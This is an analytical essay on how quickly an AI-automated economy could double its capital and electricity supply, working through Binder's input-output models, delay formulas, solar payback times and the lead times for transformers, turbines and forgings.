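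For transformers and power lines, the least certain part of the estimate is the saving from short-lived equipment. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to estimate how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made, and these estimates were not based on measurements. Some equipment can't be made much cheaper. For example, a transmission cable must be thick enough to carry its current even if it only has to last a year.

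A slow energy supply also limits growth more when the rest of the economy can grow faster. With human-related capital removed, switching to solar power lowers the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, a larger proportional fall than in Part 1. A solar power sector built with current technology takes 1.57 years to produce enough to replace itself, so it would keep the economy's growth rate below 0.64 a year however quickly factories could make other goods.

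### A solar grid built to last one year

Part 4 covers how much faster a power system could reproduce if engineers designed it for that purpose. The key quantity is the energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate the energy needed to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The growth rate of an economy that runs on such panels cannot exceed one divided by the payback time.

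Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because they contain the glass and metal needed to survive decades outdoors. Binder's panel needs to last only one year. It is a plastic film with two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometer thick. Robots unroll it on the ground and staple it down. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter, roughly a hundredth as much as a normal panel. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and solid-state converters raise the voltage for transmission, so the system needs no conventional large power transformers.

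With storage and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it. Binder calculated a minimum doubling time of 16 days after including the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them. Across four designs, with and without storage and long-distance lines, the minimum ranged from about 9 to 23 days. With up to 12 days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain, the minimum rose only to about a month.

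Much of the design is untested at this scale. The absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that reach 28% efficiency in laboratory cells but that nobody yet mass-produces in the required form. Binder assumes 25% efficiency from a thin film that survives a year of sun, rain and wind. The batteries rely on a catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 in a year. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings above the world's present 18 terawatts. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without cesium.

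The calculation also leaves out most complex machinery. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminum wire, and Binder acknowledges that they could limit growth more than energy does. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection applies especially to this grid, because its 16-day doubling time is a limit on the power supply alone. With machinery made by present methods, the whole economy would still take five and a half months to double, even if energy were free.

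## Calculating how a delay slows steady growth

An industrial base can double every year despite long waits for equipment if it orders far enough ahead. But ordering ahead means paying for equipment when the base is much smaller than it will be at delivery. This cost is small for an economy that doubles about once a year, but large for one that would otherwise double every few months.

### Why a three-year delay does not mean a three-year doubling time

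Suppose an industrial base doubles every year and needs 100 new transformers this year. In three years it will need 800. If each transformer takes three years to make, manufacturers have to start 800 now, while they finish the 100 due this year.

Each of the 800 transformers takes no more resources than usual to make. But the steel, copper and robot time must come now, from an economy one-eighth the size of the one that will use the transformers. Say that transformers normally take 1% of the resources that go into new capacity. For every 99 units that go into everything else, transformers now take eight units instead of one. The same growth therefore takes 107 units instead of 100, so the economy expands about 7% more slowly than it would with no delay.

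The doubling time would be three years only if the base waited for each batch of equipment to arrive before ordering the next, and each batch exactly doubled the stock.

### The delay formula

Let K be the stock of productive capital, and let g0 be the rate at which it would grow with no delays. After running costs and wear, the stock then yields enough resources for g0 × K of new capital each year. Now let a share s of all new capital have a production delay of T years. At any moment, the base pays for the ordinary part of the capacity that is starting up now, and for the slow part of the capacity that will start up T years later:

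(1 − s) × (new capacity now) + s × (new capacity T years from now) = g0 × K

If the economy grows steadily at rate g, new capacity now is g × K, and new capacity T years from now is larger by a factor of e^(gT). Dividing by K gives:

g(1 − s + s e^(gT)) = g0

Doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so the same equation shows how much longer each doubling takes:

doubling time with the delay ÷ doubling time without it = 1 + s(e^(gT) − 1)

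The term e^(gT) is the factor by which the economy grows during the wait. One can solve for g by trying values until the two sides match. With g0 = 0.79, s = 5% and T = 3, g = 0.60 makes the left side 0.75, which is too low. Raising g to 0.62 makes it 0.788, and 0.621 makes it 0.790. Part 3 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the simplest case, in which all capital has the same delay (s = 100%).

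The formula makes these assumptions:

- The economy has already settled into steady growth and reinvests all its output.
- New capacity always needs slow equipment in the same proportion, and technology does not change.
- The base orders the right amount in advance, so nothing else stands idle while it waits.
- The makers of slow equipment grow as fast as everything else, so T stays the same as orders rise.
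- All the resources for a slow item go into it at the start of the delay.

The last assumption exaggerates how much the delay slows growth, because a maker uses up steel, copper and labor gradually. For this reason, *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes the effective delay for a building to be about half its construction time. Time in a queue adds even less to the effective delay, because no materials have gone into the transformer yet. If the buyer plans ahead, the right value of T for a transformer with a 128-week lead time is therefore a few months rather than two and a half years.

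### Results for a three-year delay

A three-year delay is therefore a severe test. The table shows the resulting doubling times for two economies. One would double in 0.88 years without delays, which corresponds to Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year. The other is hypothetical, with g0 = 3, well above Binder's central range of 1 to 2 for reorganized production.

| Share of capital with a three-year delay | Doubling time if g0 = 0.79 | Doubling time if g0 = 3 |
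|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 years | 0.23 years |
| 1% | 0.95 years | 0.45 years |
| 5% | 1.12 years | 0.60 years |
| 10% | 1.25 years | 0.69 years |
| 25% | 1.52 years | 0.85 years |
| 100% | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

In the slower economy, a three-year delay on 1% of capital adds 26 days to each doubling. Even if all capital took three years to arrive, the economy would double in 2.2 years, less than the delay. Delays on replacement equipment add little to the doubling time. If 5% of the stock wore out each year and replacements took as long to arrive as new equipment, the doubling time in the 5% row would rise from 1.12 to 1.13 years.

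In the faster economy, a three-year delay on 1% of capital almost doubles the doubling time. The economy grows nearly 100-fold during the wait, so items that normally take 1% of investment end up taking about half of it.

A delay therefore sets no absolute minimum on the doubling time, but each further improvement in the rest of the economy achieves less. With a three-year delay on 1% of capital, raising g0 more than fivefold, from 3 to 16, would shorten the doubling time by less than a third, from 0.45 years to 0.32 (almost four months). A g0 of 16 matches the 16-day limit for Binder's redesigned power system. Shortening the delay would help more. With g0 still at 3, cutting the delay on the slow 1% from three years to one would reduce the doubling time from 0.45 years to 0.26.

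An automated economy could move from the slower case toward the faster one as its technology improved. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Raising the growth rate from 0.79 to 3 takes about two doublings, so delays that hardly matter at first could slow growth substantially after the robot population has doubled two to ten times.

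Consumption, by contrast, reduces the proportional effect of a delay. If people consumed half of the output, g0 would fall from 0.79 to about 0.4, and the doubling time without delays would be 1.75 years. A three-year delay on 5% of capital would then lengthen the doubling time by 10%, compared with 27% when the economy reinvests everything.

### How much of the capital is slow

Large transformers, gas turbines and large forgings account for about 0.3% of world investment. Gas turbine factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts of turbines a year, worth about $40 billion at $600 per kilowatt. The world bought about 4,600 large transformers in 2020. At that year's average US price, adjusted for the 77% rise since then, they would cost about $28 billion. Forgings for 31 to 37 reactors a year would add $9 billion to $13 billion. The total is about $80 billion a year, while the world invests close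 to $28 trillion, or roughly a quarter of its output.

A fast-growing industrial base would need more of this equipment because it would spend more on energy and heavy industry. A 1% share allows for about three times today's share. The 5% row also allows for other items with long lead times, such as chipmaking machines.

These small shares apply only if the base plans well. If builders finish every new plant and then wait a year for its transformer, the whole plant sits idle, so the delay applies to 100% of capital and the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.43 years. If they order the transformer a year earlier, the delay applies only to the transformer, which makes up 1% of capital, and the doubling time rises only to 0.89 years. An unexpected delay in a cheap component can slow growth far more than a long delay that builders know about in advance.

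### Binder's maximum growth rate

Binder's Part 1 derives the growth rate without delays from the 2017 US input-output tables, which cover 398 sectors and record what each industry buys from every other. It combines these with government figures on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

An invented economy with two industries, machines and steel, shows the method. Making $1 of machines a year uses up $0.30 of steel and requires $1 of machines in the factory. Making $1 of steel a year uses up $0.10 of steel and requires $1.50 of machines. Nothing wears out. To make $90 of machines a year, the economy needs $30 of steel, of which $27 goes into the machines and $3 back into steelmaking. The machine factories hold $90 of machines and the steelworks $45, for a total of $135. Adding $90 a year to a stock of $135 gives a growth rate of 0.67 a year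 and a doubling time of just over one year.

With 398 sectors, Binder solves the same problem using matrices:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every sector. For each dollar of a sector's output, the matrix A gives the inputs it uses up, D gives the equipment it has to replace, and B gives the capital it has to own. Consumption and trade are zero. The maximum growth rate is the largest g for which the equation has a solution with positive output in every sector. The solution gives the mix of industries that can grow at that rate. In this mix, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and construction makes up 19.5%, compared with 4.7%.

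*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AI does all the work, so it replaces wages with the cost of robots and computing. Its central estimate assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. The growth rate also depends on how many hours factories run.

| Factory hours | Free labor | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
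| Full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

The 0.79 in the delay examples therefore assumes that factories work around the clock but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.

Binder repeated the free-labor calculation with coarser data for 18 industrial countries. The rates averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable. The US result is not unusual, although doubling at Germany's rate would take about 1.8 years.

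### Delays in the full model

Binder accounts for delays in the same way as the simple formula. If a type of capital takes T years to enter service, the model multiplies the amount of it that each sector needs by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Slower growth lowers this multiplier, so the program starts with an estimated growth rate, calculates the multipliers, solves for a new growth rate and repeats until the answer stops changing. Capital costs measured today already include some payment for waiting. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year delay adds about 10% to them, which is small compared with the fourfold increase in capital needed when the economy doubles every year.

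Part 1 uses one delay for structures and another for equipment. The table gives the growth rate per year.

| Delay for equipment | No delay for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

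In the worst case, where structures take two years and equipment takes six months, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 18. Structures are about 49% of the capital by value, and a version of the simple formula with both delays gives nearly the same growth rate, 0.44 a year.

Binder expects robots to finish a large factory in three to six months, which makes the effective delay two to three months. The summary calculation more cautiously uses average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel. Growth is then 0.59 a year with normal downtime, which doubles the economy in 1.2 years, and 0.95 a year with no downtime, which doubles it in nine months. In a later article, Binder put the doubling time with construction delays at well under two years. If the economy reinvested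 only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

### Payback times by sector

To identify which industries hold back the economy's growth, Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time for each sector. This is how long the sector's existing capital takes to produce the amount of its own product needed, directly and through suppliers, to reproduce that capital. The economy's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the longest payback time. The table converts the payback times to days.

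| Sector | Payback time with current technology | Payback time with electricity from solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Material handling equipment | 17 days | 17 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

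With current technology, no sector comes close to limiting growth by itself. A payback time of 41 days would allow a doubling every month, whereas the whole economy in this version of the model takes 7.2 months to double. The economy grows more slowly because each sector also needs capital from all the others. Power generation becomes a tight limit only if the economy switches to today's solar panels.

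These payback times leave out delays, which can matter much more. If everything that a sector needs from itself has a delay of T years, the limit on growth becomes:

g e^(gT) = 1 ÷ payback time

With no delay, machine tools could double every 20 days. If each one took a year to enter service, the shortest possible doubling time would be 4.4 months, and with a three-year delay it would be more than nine months. Part 4 shows the same effect on a much shorter timescale. One of its solar designs takes 1.7 days to generate the energy used to make it, and an average delay of 1.8 days cuts its maximum growth rate almost in half.

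A large forging press could make the forgings for another press in about seven weeks, but Japan Steel Works took two to three years to add one. With a delay of two and a half years, presses that made forgings only for more presses could double in number about every ten months. If the whole industrial base doubled every year, new presses would use more than half of all large forging output, even though seven weeks is only about 13% of a year. If robots cut the delay to one year, new presses would use about a fifth.

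### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's Forethought note on the industrial explosion also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using two rough calculations instead of a model of the whole economy.

One estimate of doubling time compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both figures as billions). At that rate, the capital would take about two years to produce its own value. Davidson and Hadshar expect that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labor, and that better management by AI would speed up production by a factor of two to four. They conclude that doubling the capital would take roughly a year or less.

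The other calculation, which they trust less, estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small part of its factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for years. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and each robot's price would have to cover far more of that cost. A five-month doubling would also require building new factories in weeks. These corrections raise the estimate to one to two years, and cheap AI engineering work lowers it to about one year.

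Davidson and Hadshar treat construction delay as a minor factor because ambitious builders can finish a factory in under a year. The delay formula supports their view. Their manufacturing figures imply g0 = 0.48, which gives a doubling time of 1.4 years if factories reinvest continuously. If every factory took a year to build, with an effective delay of six months, this would rise to about 1.75 years.

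The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who worked on an earlier version of Binder's project, with suggesting the comparison of value added to capital. Both estimates also use US government figures for the value of capital. Forethought summarizes the result as physical infrastructure copying itself about once a year, but the appendix ends with the expectation that initial doublings will take "on the order of a few years". It cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have all doubled about every two years, as evidence that fast doubling is possible.

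### Scarce items inside broad sectors

Even 398 sectors are too few to separate large power transformers from other products. US statisticians group them with the small transformers that serve streets and buildings, and they group heavy forgings with much smaller ones. The capital figures cover only about 70 industries, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* has to assume that a transformer factory needs as much capital per dollar of output as the average maker of electrical goods.

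Siemens Energy's $421 million factory in Charlotte suggests that this assumption is roughly right. At about $6 million each, the 57 large transformers a year in the original plan would sell for roughly $350 million, so the plant costs a little more than one year's sales. This comparison leaves out suppliers' factories. But if slow equipment is only 0.3% of capital, the cost of new capacity would rise by less than 3% even if that equipment needed ten times as many resources as the tables imply.

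Averaging the delays is a more serious problem. If 1% of capital has a three-year delay and the rest has none, the average delay is only 11 days. A model that applied an 11-day delay to all capital would put the doubling time in the slower economy at 0.90 years instead of the correct 0.95. In the economy with g0 = 3, it would give 0.25 years instead of 0.45. Broad averages are good enough when growth is moderate, but they leave out most of the effect of a rare, slow item when growth is fast.

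Binder's equipment delays are also far shorter than the lead times buyers face. The longest in Part 1 is six months, whereas buyers of large transformers and turbines wait two and a half to about six years. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the gap. It bases delays on how long equipment takes to make and excludes backlogs, because they reflect the length of the queue. It then gives each sector its own delay, such as three months for a power transformer and nine to 12 months for an aircraft. If building and production are as fast as anyone has demonstrated, the maximum growth rate is 0.68 a year, close to the result with two broad delays.

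Three months is too short for a custom transformer today, but reasonable for a standard design built by robots around the clock. Leaving out the backlog is harder to justify, because it assumes makers expand as fast as their customers.

Slow equipment would make little difference to Binder's result even if that assumption were partly wrong. With delays of six months for structures and 0.1 years for other equipment, the simple formula gives a doubling time of 1.07 years. Adding a three-year delay on 1% of capital raises it to 1.11 years, about two weeks longer.

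### When a larger sector can compensate for a long delay

The argument about chips in the comments on Part 1 depended on the same assumption. The reader who saw chips as a likely bottleneck conceded that they might not become one until the fourth doubling. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that a larger chip sector could make up for long lead times, but this claim was only about an economy that already had the right mix of industries, not about growth from today's equipment. Binder also admitted that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector, and planned to check.

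The claim that chips are a small part of the capital depends on their cost. In Part 1's results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robot bodies and computing lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, as much as the longest delays in the model do. However, Binder later wrote that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, ASML can make about 65 of its most advanced machines a year and quotes lead times of 12 to 18 months. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the chip factory. In an economy that doubled every year, a nine-month delay would require ASML to start about 1.7 machines for every one that entered service. A larger sector could manage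 that, but it is much less certain that ASML could raise its output from 65 machines to 130 in a year, because its suppliers of specialized parts would have to double their output too.

Binder's reply is therefore right about the delay itself. If the makers of slow equipment and all their suppliers grow as fast as the economy, the queue disappears, and the remaining manufacturing time slows growth only slightly. The table shows how much a delay on 1% of capital adds to the doubling time.

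| Delay | Roughly equivalent to | Added if g0 = 0.79 | Added if g0 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | A large transformer made by robots | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1 year | A gas turbine made by robots, at the slow end | 4 days | 11 days |
| 3 years | Today's lead times, with the queue | 26 days | 81 days |

The time needed to build new factories does not cap growth either, as long as makers start enough of them early enough. A transformer plant that takes a year to build is another piece of capital that arrives after a delay.

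The reply fails if the makers cannot grow as fast as their customers, however much the economy spends on them. Suppose transformer makers can double their output only every two and a half years, the pace of the fastest past expansions, while the rest of the economy tries to double every year. After three years, buyers want eight times as many transformers, but the makers can supply only 2.3 times as many. If nothing can replace the transformers, the economy eventually has to slow to doubling every two and a half years, even if transformers are only 1% of its capital.

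## Estimating the first doubling from today's equipment

An automated economy that started with today's factories would probably need four to five years to double its electricity supply, and then about two years to double it again. This estimate comes from Binder's model of the US economy. It could be several years too short if transformer and turbine makers expand only as fast as they have in the past, or too long if they start expanding well before capable robots arrive.

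### Why the first doubling takes longest

Transformers and power plants last for decades, so the equipment now in service represents many years of production. Suppose that makers deliver 3% of the existing stock each year and that nothing wears out. At constant output, the stock would take 33 years to double. If output grows steadily instead, the time is:

time to the first doubling = ln(1 + r ÷ f) ÷ r

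Here f is initial yearly output as a share of the stock, and r is the growth rate of output. If output doubles every year, r is 0.69, r ÷ f is about 23, and the stock doubles in 3.18 ÷ 0.69 = 4.6 years.

| Output doubles every | First doubling of the stock | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.6 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 7.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.4 years |
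| 3 years | 9.4 years | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |

Later doublings of the stock are faster because annual output is larger relative to the stock. If output doubles every year, it grows 24-fold during the first doubling of the stock, and makers go from delivering 3% of the original stock each year to 36% of the enlarged stock.

Retirements delay the first doubling only slightly if output grows fast. If 1.5% of the stock wore out each year, the delay would be six weeks with output doubling every year and eight months with output doubling every three years.

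### How much of the stock makers deliver each year

For small transformers, 3% is close to the real figure. *Distribution Transformer Demand*, from the US government energy laboratory NREL, estimates that 60 to 80 million distribution transformers are in service and that yearly additions and replacements equal 2.5% to 3% of that number.

Large power transformers are harder to assess. ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*, which traces common transformer statistics to their origins, found no public count of the units in service. The US Department of Energy has said only that there could be tens of thousands. US buyers received about 750 in 2019, and deliveries have since grown by roughly half. If 20,000 to 50,000 are in service, yearly deliveries are 2.3% to 5.6% of the stock.

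Generating capacity is growing faster. The world added 693 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity in 2025, or 85.7% of all capacity growth, according to UNFCCC's *Renewable power generation records its fastest growth ever*, which summarizes data from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Total growth was therefore about 809 GW, or 8% of the world's 10.5 terawatts (TW) of capacity. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* puts new renewables at 800 GW, which would raise total growth to about 9%.

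These shares overstate the growth in usable electricity, because most of the new plants are solar farms. IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights 2026* (2026) puts the latest yearly growth at 15.5% for renewable capacity but only 9.8% for renewable generation. If solar panels average 15% of their peak output, wind turbines 25% and other plants 50%, the capacity added in 2025 could raise the world's electricity output by about 5%.

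China's generating capacity is growing much faster than the world average. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that capacity rose 16.1% in 2025 to 3.89 TW, with solar up 35.4% and wind up 22.9%. Using the same averages, this expansion could raise China's electricity output by about 10.5%, which would double output in seven years if sustained. Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026) put the total at 4.01 TW at the end of May 2026. That is slower growth than in 2025, although Chinese developers often connect new plants late in the year.

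The table applies the formula to each case. The figure for gas plants assumes a world fleet of very roughly 2,000 GW.

| Equipment | Yearly additions as a share of the stock | First doubling if output doubles every year | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US distribution transformers | 2.5–3% | 4.6–4.8 years | 7.3–7.8 years | 9.4–10.1 years |
| US large power transformers (rough) | 2.3–5.6% | 3.7–5.0 years | 5.7–8.1 years | 7.1–10.5 years |
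| World gas-fired plants (rough) | 3% | 4.6 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| World generating capacity | 8% | 3.3 years | 4.8 years | 5.9 years |
| World generating capacity, adjusted for average output | 5% | 3.9 years | 6.0 years | 7.5 years |
| China's generating capacity, adjusted for average output | 10.5% | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 5.0 years |

The starting level of output matters less than how fast output grows. China's adjusted share is three and a half times the 3% in the original example, but starting from the larger share shortens the first doubling by less than two years if output doubles every year.

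Heavy forgings start from a better position than transformers. If the world's forges made only reactor parts, they could supply enough for 34 to 41 GW of new reactors a year, about a tenth of the roughly 400 GW now in operation.

### Binder's model of the transition

Part 2 of Binder's series estimates the first doubling for the whole US economy, using 71 sectors because the calculation is too slow with 398. An imaginary planner decides how much each sector produces and where to invest. No sector can produce more than its installed capital allows, and new capital has to come from what is left after running costs, wear and consumption. Consumption and net exports stay at today's level.

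The planner's final goal hardly affects the result. A planner who wanted as much electricity as possible in ten years and one who wanted as many shoes as possible would both begin by building machinery, steelworks and factories. They would switch to electricity or shoes only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem.

Today's economy makes few of the goods such a planner needs. In the model, output of machinery and metals starts so low that it doubles within months, while construction takes somewhat longer to double. Utilities grow the slowest of the key sectors because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output as a proxy for energy supply and as the best single guide to the size of the economy.

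| Scenario | First doubling of utilities output | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, present plant hours | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Robots at expected cost, present plant hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Robots at expected cost, plants running around the clock | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

With plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight, so robots are not what limits the economy's growth.

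These results assume that new capital starts working immediately and that people consume no more than they do today. The next table assumes that plants run around the clock, and it adds construction delays and limits on the share of output reinvested.

| Share of output reinvested | First doubling with no delay | With a half-year delay | With a one-year delay | Second doubling with a half-year delay |
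|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |

Binder considers an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for robot builders, which gives the estimate of four to five years. Reinvesting more than about 70% does not help, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

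A half-year delay adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, more than three times the length of the delay. One reason is that the economy has to make machinery before it can build many more power plants, so the delays accumulate. The model also starts with nothing on order, so no new capital arrives during the first six months. A real economy would already have power plants under construction and transformers on the way.

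### Slower products inside the 71 sectors

Utilities buy large transformers and turbines from manufacturers. The model's 71 sectors, which are even broader than the 398 in Part 1, group transformers with household appliances and turbines with other machinery. A washing machine factory therefore counts as capacity to make transformers, and when the model's machinery output doubles within months, turbine output implicitly doubles too.

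If annual transformer output starts at 3% of the stock, makers would have to double output every 10 to 14 months for the stock to double in four to five years. The fastest past expansions by heavy equipment makers took two and a half to three years, or possibly 18 months at GE's turbine plant in Greenville. The stock of transformers would take 8.4 years to double if output doubled every two and a half years, and six years if output doubled every 18 months.

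Makers relied on human workers for those expansions, so robots should allow faster growth. But new factories also need specialized machinery. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), a Hitachi Energy executive says that equipment for transformer factories can take two to four years to procure, especially the advanced systems used for large units. If output stayed flat for three years while makers waited for machinery and then doubled every year, the first doubling would take 7.5 years instead of 4.6. Running existing plants for longer hours would recover some of that time, and part of the wait for machinery is probably also time spent behind other orders.

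China's recent growth suggests that heavy equipment need not limit electricity growth so severely. Developers there found enough transformers to connect about 540 GW of new capacity in one year, without capable robots. Doubling electricity output in four to five years would require growth of 15% to 19% a year. That is well above China's adjusted 10.5%, but it seems achievable for an economy with China's factories and unlimited labor. It would be harder for the United States, which imports most of its large transformers.

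### Idle capacity, existing equipment and imports

US utilities run at 73% of capacity in the data behind *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, so running existing power plants at full capacity would raise output by 37%. This probably explains part of the drop from 4.3 years to 2.4 in the round-the-clock scenario. Some of the unused capacity is needed at peak hours, but robot-run factories could do their most power-intensive work at other times.

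Many transformers also have room to spare. Several utilities reported that their distribution transformers most often peak at 45% to 55% of rated load, according to NREL, although an association of rural cooperatives reported average loading of 80%. If existing transformers could carry 50% more load, the stock would have to grow by only a third to serve twice the load. If transformer production doubled every two and a half years, that growth would take 5.1 years, compared with 8.4 years to double the stock.

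Heavier loading makes transformers hotter and wears out their insulation sooner. An economy that doubled every year or two could accept the shorter life, since it could soon replace them easily. Large power transformers are a harder case because grid operators leave spare capacity so that the remaining units can carry the load when one fails. Using that margin for growth would increase the risk of blackouts.

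Reusing other assets would help much less. Binder's model includes an option to dismantle some of the roughly $50 trillion of US buildings and equipment and reuse the parts. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of their value, doing so would save only a few months. Most of the assets are in use, and many are houses.

Imports could help a country that automated before the others. OK Energy Today's *U.S. now leads world for new gas power development* (2026) reports that 252 GW of proposed plants would expand the US gas fleet by nearly 50%, which implies a current fleet of a little over 500 GW. If world turbine output started at 65 GW a year and doubled every two and a half years, it would total another 500 GW in about four years. The United States could double its gas fleet in that time only if it bought every turbine the world made. If all countries tried to grow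 at once, imports would not add to the total supply.

### The effect of ordering ahead

Makers may have some warning before full automation. Forethought expects AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, partly because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Makers that expected this could order factory machinery and expand in the meantime.

The table shows how much this could help if output at the start of the preparation is 3% of the stock. In every case, output eventually doubles every year once robots are available.

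| Preparation before full automation | Yearly output when automation arrives, as a share of the stock | First doubling after automation |
|---|---|---|
| None, and factory machinery takes three years to arrive | 3% | 7.5 years |
| None, but makers can expand immediately | 3% | 4.6 years |
| Three years of growth at the pace of GE Vernova's current plans, doubling about every seven years | 3.7% | 4.3 years |
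| Three years of growth at the fastest usual pace, doubling every two and a half years | 6.0% | 3.6 years |
| Six years of growth at the fastest usual pace | 10.8% | 2.9 years |

Having the factory machinery ready when robots arrive saves the most time, almost three years. Expanding rapidly for three years beforehand saves another year.

Some of this investment has begun, though for data centers rather than robot factories. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) reported that US gas capacity under construction rose 76% in the first half of 2026 to 52 GW, about a tenth of the existing fleet. According to S&P Global, Hitachi Energy plans to spend $6 billion on factory expansions by 2027, double its spending in the previous three years.

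An order adds capacity only if a maker expands in response. Otherwise, a buyer who orders early just moves ahead of other buyers. According to Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, two-thirds of the gas projects in development worldwide have not named a turbine maker. US investment in gas power tripled in 2025, but Gabbatiss (2026), in *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power*, attributed part of the increase to soaring turbine prices. Hitachi Energy says it invests only when its backlog or customer agreements already cover the new output, so it is responding to known demand rather than preparing for an economy that doubles every year.

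A slump before robots arrive could undo some of the preparation. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which AI investment shifts income toward owners of capital, who save more of it. Their savings lower interest rates and can eventually sustain a much larger capital stock. Investors with accurate expectations would not invest enough to start this process, but overoptimistic investors might. The economy can remain in the high-capital state if it has installed enough capital by the time they discover their mistake, but the transition fails if they discover it too soon.

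For heavy equipment, the outcome would depend on what makers had finished before the slump. A transformer factory that had already opened could still be useful when robots arrived, but a canceled order would add no capacity. Even finished factories might close during a long slump, since turbine makers seem to have lost a lot of capacity after demand fell in the 2010s.

A delay of several years is therefore most plausible if automation arrives suddenly or after a slump, because makers would have to wait for factory machinery before expanding much. The delay is most likely to be short if the present boom continues for several years and makers come to trust it. Current expansion plans would add too little capacity to shorten the first doubling by more than a few months, but they would leave makers with trained suppliers and newer factories.

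### The assumptions that matter most

The table shows the effect of changing each main assumption one at a time. The transformer stock results come from the stock formula, and the electricity results come from Binder's model.

| Assumption | Change | First doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of transformer output | Doubles every 2.5 years instead of every year | 4.6 → 8.4 years (transformers) |
| Spare transformer capacity, with output doubling every 2.5 years | Existing units carry 50% more load | 8.4 → 5.1 years (transformers) |
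| Average delay for new capital | One year instead of none | 2.4 → 5.6 years (electricity) |
| Wait for factory machinery | Three years instead of none | 4.6 → 7.5 years (transformers) |
| Plant hours | Around the clock instead of present hours | 4.3 → 2.4 years (electricity) |
| Share of output reinvested, with a half-year delay | 30% instead of 70% | 4.1 → 5.3 years (electricity) |
| Starting output | 6% of the stock instead of 3% | 4.6 → 3.7 years (transformers) |

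The estimate also depends on the starting date. Binder's model starts when robots can already do every job, and it assumes investors immediately put all available resources into growth. If companies first spent two years learning to run automated factories, a forecaster counting from the first capable robots would have to add most of that time. On the other hand, the model uses today's mix of industries, and the economy may already be making more machinery and electrical equipment by the time full automation is possible.
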